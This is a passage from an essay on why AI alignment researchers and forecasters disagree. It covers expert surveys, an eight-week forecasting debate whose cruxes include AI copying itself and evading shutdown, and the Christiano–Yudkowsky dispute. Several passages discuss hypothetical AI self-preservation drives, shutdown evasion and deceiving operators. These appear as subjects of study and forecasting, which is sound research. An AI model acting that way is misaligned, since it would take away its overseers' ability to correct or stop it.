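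The deadline can't explain all the low scores given to theory, because the importance question had no deadline. Eleven people rated the importance of embedded agency, with an average of 3.55. Three people rated the importance of studying how training algorithms search for good settings, with an average of only 2. A short deadline is also reasonable for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon, though the survey didn't ask respondents when they expect them.

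### How much a few raters can show

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting new abilities, and all three gave it a 5. If the fourth person, who rated only its tractability, had given its importance a 3, the area would have dropped from first place to joint fourth. The bottom three areas had three raters each. An average of three or four ratings can easily be very high or low by chance, so areas with few raters tend to end up at the top or bottom of a ranking.

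Latent capabilities had sixteen raters, so its average importance rating is noticeably more precise than that of feature and circuit analysis, which had seven raters who disagreed. If the raters were a random sample of experts, the usual 95% margin of error would put the average between about 4.0 and 4.7 for latent capabilities, and between 1.8 and the top of the scale for feature and circuit analysis. But the raters weren't a random sample, since about nine in ten of the people invited didn't take part, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

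Different experts also rated different areas, and some rate more generously than others. Four people rated access control, while fourteen or fifteen others rated evaluation methodology. If one of the four had rated the tractability of access control two points higher, access control would have scored higher than evaluation methodology once importance had 61% of the weight.

The 29 areas with too few ratings include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so the survey gives little evidence about much of the work that Jha and colleagues call Social Judiciousness. The survey's definition of severe harm, which starts at 100 deaths or $10 billion, may also have discouraged people who study discrimination from responding.

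### Have the experts read the same things?

The imaginary researchers Maya and Ruth had read the same papers. Real experts often haven't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

People in the cluster Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and consider catastrophic risks overstated. Those in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

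The opinions in each cluster tend to go together, but a person can hold some from both. Before doing any reading for the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two opinions are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

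Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.) 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight.

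People who knew AI safety terms such as "scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. The relationship is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated.

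An experiment within the survey might have helped to settle this. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. If sceptics only lacked information, the warnings would probably have had some effect. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading.

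Respondents may also know an idea without knowing its name. About half expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which are a central example of instrumental convergence, so at least 14% of the sample expected this while having little or no familiarity with the term.

These results make it unsafe to assume that AI experts in general disagree about shared evidence. They are weaker evidence about disagreement between alignment researchers, because at most about ten of the respondents worked on AI safety, and those people knew the safety terms much better. (They knew some standard machine-learning concepts slightly less well than the others did, so the gap runs in both directions.)

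Alignment researchers probably have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey each rated only about a tenth of the research areas. When a specialist in neural-network circuits and a specialist in formal proof disagree about which of their fields deserves more money, each has probably read far more about their own field. Their disagreement is not yet the kind permissivists have in mind, which is between people with the same evidence. They could start to share evidence by reading each other's best papers.

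### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports an older survey that compared about 125 alignment researchers' opinions with their guesses about everyone else's. Nearly all of them found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people in the field. AE Studio, which ran the survey, donated $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response.

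In early 2024 these researchers generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They also generally didn't think existing work covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least about theory.

Berg and colleagues see this as a reason to fund neglected approaches, which AE Studio itself works on. They suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. The survey didn't test that explanation. Doubts about coverage also don't show which missing approaches would be any good. Respondents could think, without contradiction, that the field needs new ideas and that existing theoretical ideas are unpromising.

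The respondents accurately predicted how the community would rank research directions. But they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, and that most considered alignment work incompatible with making AI more capable. Such mistakes matter for conciliationists, who think people should move their beliefs towards those of peers who disagree with them. A conciliationist who relied on this mistaken impression of her colleagues' views about AGI would have moved away from what most of them believed.

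O'Brien and colleagues later found a similar preference for evaluations over theory, but their finer categories showed that support for interpretability varied with the type of work. Checking and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, with a low combined variance of 0.44, whereas feature and circuit analysis ranked 60th and raters disagreed sharply about it. People who favour "interpretability" may therefore have different work in mind, and they disagree about how fully researchers should aim to understand neural networks.

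### One question, several readings

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) surveyed the attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, but they agreed more about where to put additional effort.

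The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", and scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". Preventing people from using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards less work. Almost all of that lean came from people who didn't expect AGI until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

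One critic suggested that people had understood the question differently. Some may have assumed a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one cause means less for another. Suppose two attendees both rank human takeover above AI takeover. The first assumes a growing budget and answers +2 for human takeover and +1 for AI takeover. The second assumes a fixed budget and answers +1 and −1. Their average for AI takeover is zero, and they seem to disagree about whether it needs more work, even though they rank the two causes in the same order.

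The question was also about additional resources, so a low score doesn't mean that respondents think a cause is unimportant. When the organisers asked respondents to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research. The others may have thought that it was already well funded compared with policy work and advocacy. One respondent said that all the risks were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected.

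The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, recommended essays to them arguing for more attention to human takeover, and then polled them. He guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that there was some such effect but thought many people had probably answered before reading the essays.

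Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of public polls in 2026. Many voters explained their answers, so the polls produced clearer examples of people reading a question differently. In the first round, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked whether robust alignment requires intervening during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Someone should disagree if they think later training is enough, but also if they think that no current method will work and that the field needs a new paradigm. The organisers confirmed that they meant "disagree" to cover both views, so the result can't distinguish optimists about current methods from pessimists.

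Another respondent worried that research on the suffering of digital minds might backfire, and asked whether this should lower her rating of its scope or of its tractability. The organisers said tractability, but someone who answered without asking could reasonably have chosen scope.

For the second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) added definitions to many of the statements. One person still took a statement to mean its opposite at first, another changed an answer considerably after seeing a comment, and a third said his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions.

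In its report on the second round, CaML compared 1,444 public votes on 15 statements with the answers of a panel of 14 researchers. The widest gap was over whether additional work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than additional work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the public −1.2. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more were particularly interested in suffering. CaML accepted the criticism. The gap may mostly reflect whom CaML invited, so it is not good evidence that experts and the public disagree.

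The statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering split the public more than any other. People who agreed tended to compare the attention this suffering gets with how much of it there is, while people who disagreed tended to compare it with how much most humans care. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about who works on what and still vote in opposite directions. CaML also couldn't tell voters who had considered a statement and settled on the middle from those who didn't know.

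### Explaining a spread of ratings

Nobody knows why the twelve people who rated verifiable architectures disagreed so much. A respondent who rated their importance at 2 may know that present methods can prove useful things only about fairly small systems, and doubt that they will ever do better. In that case she misread the question, because respondents were supposed to assume success when rating importance, and her doubts belong under tractability. Or she may have a different forecast from other respondents, and expect the worst harm to come from people misusing AI systems that work exactly as designed.

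The survey asked about importance and tractability separately, so the spread in answers can't be explained by respondents weighting the two differently. But judging importance also involves deciding how much different outcomes matter. Two people may expect the same reduction in risk and disagree about whether it is "significant", perhaps because one cares mostly about preventing extinction and the other would be glad to prevent a single disaster that killed a few hundred people.

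A few more questions would help to separate these explanations. An interviewer could ask her to assume that the method works and every major developer uses it, then rate the area again. If her rating rises to 5, her doubts were about feasibility. If it stays at 2, the interviewer could ask her and someone who gave a 5 which disasters would still happen and how likely they are. If their answers differ, they disagree in their forecasts, and if not, the remaining difference is about values or the meaning of "significant". O'Brien and colleagues recommend follow-up workshops to explore the reasons behind ratings, and respondents could ask each other these questions there.

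## What happened when opposed experts debated for weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, paid 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI to spend eight weeks finding out why. The project was more demanding than the workshops that O'Brien and colleagues later recommended. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in December 2025.

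The participants debated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, not which alignment agendas to pursue. The project is therefore good evidence about how experts respond to each other's arguments, but only indirect evidence about disputes over agendas.

### The 2022 tournament

The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on various dangers, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments, yet neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

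Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and doubted that anyone could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Another critic noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. So the institute tried again with fewer people, a single main question and much more help.

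### Eight weeks of debate

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

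The sceptics read essays that make the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, and most of the other discussion took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

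Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. There was no similar group that didn't debate, so we can't tell how much of even this small change the debate caused.

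### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events in the longer run, or had worldviews that differed about much more than AI.

They found "moderate evidence" against the first explanation. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched the other group's own. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, though some complained that their opponents still misunderstood them.

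A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. An outcome is less likely the more conditions it requires. If ten things each have an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten is about 11%. A person's forecast therefore depends a lot on whether she thinks of survival or extinction as the outcome with many conditions. The omission suggests that people can summarise most of an opponent's reasons and still miss the central one, although the sceptics may have had little chance to learn this argument, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant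 making it.

### Measuring a crux

To test the second explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to tell good cruxes from bad ones. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others, some of which were fuller versions of questions among the 33. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The organisers worked out the risk if the answer was no.

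*Value of information* is how much a person expects an answer to reduce her uncertainty about the catastrophe. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone who thinks the chances are even:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value of information = H(now) − [chance of yes × H(if yes) + chance of no × H(if no)]

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, a hypothetical forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The entropy of her forecast, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.2173 now and would be 0.2575 after a yes or 0.1887 after a no. Weighted by her probabilities for each answer, those two average 0.2128, so she expects the answer to reduce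 her entropy by 0.0045. That is about 2% of the reduction she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A question this informative was among the best for the concerned group.

*Value of discrimination* is how much an answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by how much accuracy each person would gain, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. For forecasts *a* and *b*, the two gains add up to:

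gap = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

value of discrimination = gap now − [chance of yes × gap if yes + chance of no × gap if no]

The odds of *a* are a ÷ (1 − a). The two people usually disagree about the chance of a yes, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A negative value means the answer would probably increase their disagreement.

### Why the best crux would close only 5% of the gap

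The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

| Forecast | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
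|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | 16.5 points |
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise chance of a yes is about 22%. With that weight, the average gap after the answer arrives is 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35%, which is where the figure of about 5% comes from. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, apparently by applying that percentage to the original gap.)

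The reduction is small partly because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by how likely Yael thinks a yes is. If Yael is right about that likelihood, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It narrows only if a yes is less likely than Yael thinks, and it falls to about 20.9 points if Blake's estimate of 15% is correct. More generally, if two people agree about how likely an answer is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer together on this measure. A good crux has to be a question they disagree about now but whose answer would lead them to similar conclusions. Blake and Yael disagree somewhat about what METR will find, and much more about what the finding would mean.

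The sceptics' low forecasts also limit the expected convergence. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The median sceptic would raise her forecast to 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but she gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned group worrying a little less if 2030 passes without one.

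Other explanations are less discouraging. Events before 2030 may be weak evidence about the rest of the century, or the participants may have missed better questions. They also considered the questions one at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprising answers together would have changed their views.

### Different cruxes for each group

The two groups' lists of the five most informative questions for 2030 did not overlap. Median forecasts for a few of these questions show how differently the groups would have responded to the same news.

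| News by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original forecast) | 25% | 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1.0% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 28% | 1.0% |

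The concerned group expected powerful AI fairly soon, so they thought the danger depended largely on whether anyone could align it. The sceptics thought people would probably solve alignment anyway, and that killing everyone would be hard even for a hostile AI. They also put little weight on theoretical arguments without real examples. For these reasons, the sceptics' most informative questions were about technologies that could kill everyone, an AI interfering in an election, and developers shutting down an expensive system because it had sought power.

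Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. That is reasonable, but if every superforecaster waits for the others, new evidence may be slow to persuade any of them. The finding also fits Elga's observation that people in large disputes rarely treat each other as peers. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference to them if those researchers changed their minds.

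Consciousness researchers have met a similar problem when rival theorists design experiments together. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, an experiment in a young field may test one theory directly, while supporters of the others need extra assumptions to predict anything. If the designers insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up with a test that isn't central to any theory. The same could happen to alignment researchers who look only for questions that matter to both sides.

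The details of these rankings are not very reliable, because the groups were small and most forecasts took ten minutes. For a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group's median forecast if the answer was yes was 37% in the short version and 17% in the longer one. Wording also mattered. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power and avoid shutdown, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behaviour had no value to the median member of either group. Some participants thought such papers would be easy to produce.

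### The next thousand years

On the third explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups agreed more when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
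| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians for separate questions, so the columns need not add up to 100%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that machines would take much longer to master physical work than mental work.

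Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The agreement over a thousand years is weaker than it looks, because two people can give the same total probability while fearing different outcomes, and no one has checked forecasts over such a long period. For alignment research, the timing may matter more than the total because it affects whether slow agendas are worth supporting.

### Starting points

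The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one, *Homo sapiens*, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this last difference means. One said it counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects, since otherwise the group may be making an exception for a conclusion it is attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. A third accepted this but said that long arguments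 about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that it is too weak.

The third commenter's reply is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that a good record on short-term political questions carries over to questions about unprecedented technology. The institute hasn't tested whether the two groups would treat theoretical arguments the same way in other debates, so this explanation has the least evidence.

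### Checking the 2022 forecasts

If one side had predicted the near future much better, that might be a reason to trust its view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

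Over all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The experts seem to have expected faster technological progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended past trends.

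The institute found no significant correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk. The resolved questions give some support to the concerned view on the speed of AI progress, but speed was only part of the dispute. In 2023 the median sceptic said that if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, her forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12%.

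### Causes or values

*Why They Disagree* (2025) covers a much larger public argument. It maps the reasons that leading AI optimists and pessimists gave on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, for their views on extinction, jobs and personal relationships. The two sides disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and less about morality. An algorithm reconstructed the arguments from what the speakers said, so the method didn't need their cooperation.

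The paper notes that the institute's project led to a similar conclusion. But the institute's participants were estimating a probability, so moral disagreements had little chance to appear. Podcast guests may also leave out moral premises that they expect listeners to share. The paper studies the reasons people give, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. It is fairly good evidence that public arguments about AI risk are mostly about facts, but much weaker evidence about the choice of an agenda, which requires deciding which harms to prevent first.

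Some of the institute's findings probably apply to disagreements over alignment agendas. Alignment researchers can also understand each other's arguments and remain unconvinced, trust their own colleagues most, and need different evidence to change their minds. The 5% figure probably doesn't apply, because it reflects forecasts as low as 0.1% and a seventy-year gap between the evidence and the outcome. Researchers who disagree about whether a monitor catches a particular kind of deception can sometimes find out in a few months. They also usually have more training in common than a superforecaster and an AI safety researcher do, so each may learn more from the other's change of mind.

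### Double crux and joint experiments

*Double crux* is a method for two people who disagree, taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Each person looks for claims her view depends on, meaning that she would change her view if she changed her mind about the claim. The two compare their lists until they find a claim that they disagree about and that both their views depend on. They then discuss or test that claim instead of the original one.

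For Maya and Ruth, the claim might be that a strong model can detect when someone is testing it. Ruth's doubts about good test results depend on that claim, and Maya would share those doubts if she came to believe it.

No controlled comparison of double crux with ordinary discussion seems to have been published. The institute's project comes closest to a test, since its participants spent weeks looking for shared cruxes with the help of moderators. The results are discouraging, but they don't refute the method, because participants were limited to questions that would have clear answers by 2030. This ruled out cruxes such as whether to trust arguments with many steps.

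In most *adversarial collaborations*, opposed scientists go further and run an experiment they designed together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether participants changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant in the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a joint experiment can be useful even when nobody changes sides.

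AI may make such projects easier to run. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a dispute among psychologists about how much members of minority groups stand out (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Psychologists can test a claim like that on volunteers once they agree on a design, so AI assistance could work well there without helping much with forecasts about 2100. It seems more promising for agenda disputes that depend on an experiment with current models. But both sides would have to trust the assistant, and some alignment researchers might not trust one built by a company whose methods they dispute.

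### Whether debate is worth the time

One can argue that researchers should leave old disagreements alone. The easy misunderstandings have usually been cleared up, and what remains may depend on judgements that people can't fully put into words. The institute's 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project, estimated from the median hours in each group, and few of them changed their forecasts because of the arguments. Researchers who spent that time on their own agendas might have produced results that did more to settle the dispute.

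Rosenberg and colleagues hope that others will find better cruxes, and suggest that smaller groups, longer projects or in-person meetings might work better. This is possible, but supporters of any disappointing method can say the same. A better reply is that debate can be useful without producing agreement. A participant suggested the survey about the next thousand years, which showed that the groups disagreed less about whether AI would do great harm than about when. Funders and new researchers, who haven't yet committed to a side, may also learn more from a careful debate than the debaters do.

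Before organising a similar debate about research agendas, it would help to ask the participants what they would work on if they lost. If eight weeks of argument lowered Maya's confidence in present methods from 92% to 60%, that would be a remarkable success by the institute's standards, but she would still go back to the same experiments.

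## The dispute between theory-first and experiment-first research

Alignment researchers have argued for about a decade over whether to study the kind of AI systems that companies are building or to work out a theory of intelligence first. The best-documented version is between Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's researchers wanted to develop "principled" systems whose reasoning people could follow, built on something like probability theory. Christiano wanted to align "messy" systems, which developers make by adjusting a neural network until it performs well, usually without knowing how it works inside.

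The two sides agreed about much of the danger. Both thought that a highly intelligent system could have worthless goals, that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures would only lead to new ones. Evidence for these claims therefore doesn't favour either side.

### Messy or principled systems

MIRI's researchers thought people were still confused about what good reasoning is. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of pi can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, yet standard probability theory gives the true digit a probability of 1. A developer could train a network to make good guesses about mathematics without resolving this confusion, but MIRI's researchers thought the confusion would then be hidden inside the network.

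MIRI's researchers preferred programs like minimax, a standard procedure for playing chess that picks the move that leaves the player best off if the opponent always replies as well as possible. This is an idealised version of how people plan, so one can explain why the program makes a particular move. If nobody could give a similar explanation of an AI system's behaviour, they saw little reason to believe that the system was aligned.

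Christiano doubted that safety researchers, a small minority in AI, would find a better way of building it than everyone else. He thought that if their principled system was less capable, most people would use something else. He therefore looked for a general way to make aligned systems from whatever methods developers were using, without making the systems less capable. He also took the success of deep learning as a sign that good reasoning might be as untidy as biology.

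However, Christiano's early work was hardly experimental. In his *capability amplification* proposal, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant, developers train a new assistant to match the results, and the cycle repeats. Christiano defended the proposal mainly by argument. Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, complained that Christiano's answers to some objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. The two sides then differed mostly about which systems to reason about. That difference affected how much they later expected to learn from experiments, because researchers can already experiment on messy systems.

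Christiano was fairly clear about what would change his mind. He wanted the extra work of alignment to grow more slowly than the cost of the system. Suppose that aligning a $1 billion system costs another $10 million, and that aligning a $100 billion system costs another $100 million. The extra cost has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, so developers have little reason to skip it. If someone showed that the extra cost of aligning some kind of system had to stay at, say, half the total, his most ambitious goal would be impossible. He even suggested a possible case, an AI that models how people judge translations and then searches for the translation the model rates highest. (Presumably a hard enough search would find text that exploits the model's mistakes.)

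MIRI's side had no comparable test. Its argument depended on the claim that it is hard to imagine another good reason to trust an AI system, so critics could have answered it by offering one. But the two sides could easily have disagreed about whether any proposed reason was good enough.

### Looking for something to bet on

In late 2021, MIRI published a series of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and about consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their results. Yudkowsky thought these ideas describe real systems well, while Ngo thought they were wrong, or at least much messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed.

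The participants also looked for recent events that favoured one view over another. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. In a conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that the program EfficientZero might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view", because it had reportedly learned Atari games from far less experience than one might expect. But he admitted he couldn't easily find out how much experience an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, so he didn't know how big the jump was. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that the abilities of the language model GPT-3 were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. Neither event is a good test, because it's hard to know afterwards what each man would have predicted.

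In another conversation, between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, MIRI's Rob Bensinger asked why it mattered that most innovations have small effects. He pointed out that if there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science without enormous computing power, it exists regardless of the history of technology. But nobody knows whether there is such an algorithm, and the history is some evidence about how often people find one.

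Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on predicting whether an AI system would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They agreed to score the result in bits, where one bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had considered that twice as likely as Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had considered that outcome 1.1 times as likely as Yudkowsky had (92% against 84%).

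Yudkowsky won the bet when the gold-medal results came out in July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its model had worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and that the methods behind it were not specific to the Olympiad.

This deserves only a little credit. Christiano had written that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and his estimate was close to that of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had also warned that a gold medal could mean very different things, depending on whether that year's problems suited AI systems. More importantly, the bet was about how fast AI would improve. Someone could have confidently predicted the medal without knowing whether experiments on the winning system would help align its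 successors.

They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clear example that would be settled in time to matter.

### Christiano's list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives many reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement.

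In one of the agreements, Christiano concedes a good deal to the theorists. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, and this often settles disputes about methods too. But he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it in time. He therefore thinks the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of its most general questions.

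Christiano's first disagreement with Yudkowsky limits this concession. Yudkowsky had argued that humanity must succeed on its "first critical try", meaning the first time that a misaligned system could kill everyone. Christiano agrees, but argues that researchers can still learn from earlier failures. For example, they can build small models of the feared problems and try to meet standards of understanding that current methods don't meet. Whether such work is enough preparation depends on how much the first critical try will differ from the earlier tests, and the two men disagree about that.

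Christiano also complains that Yudkowsky's track record is impossible to assess, because his predictions apply only at some later stage of AI development. He names two testable views that Yudkowsky held. Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would be proved wrong about the Higgs boson, and he thought that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano says that if Yudkowsky's intuitions came from evidence, they should help him predict something better than people who don't share them. He offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose.

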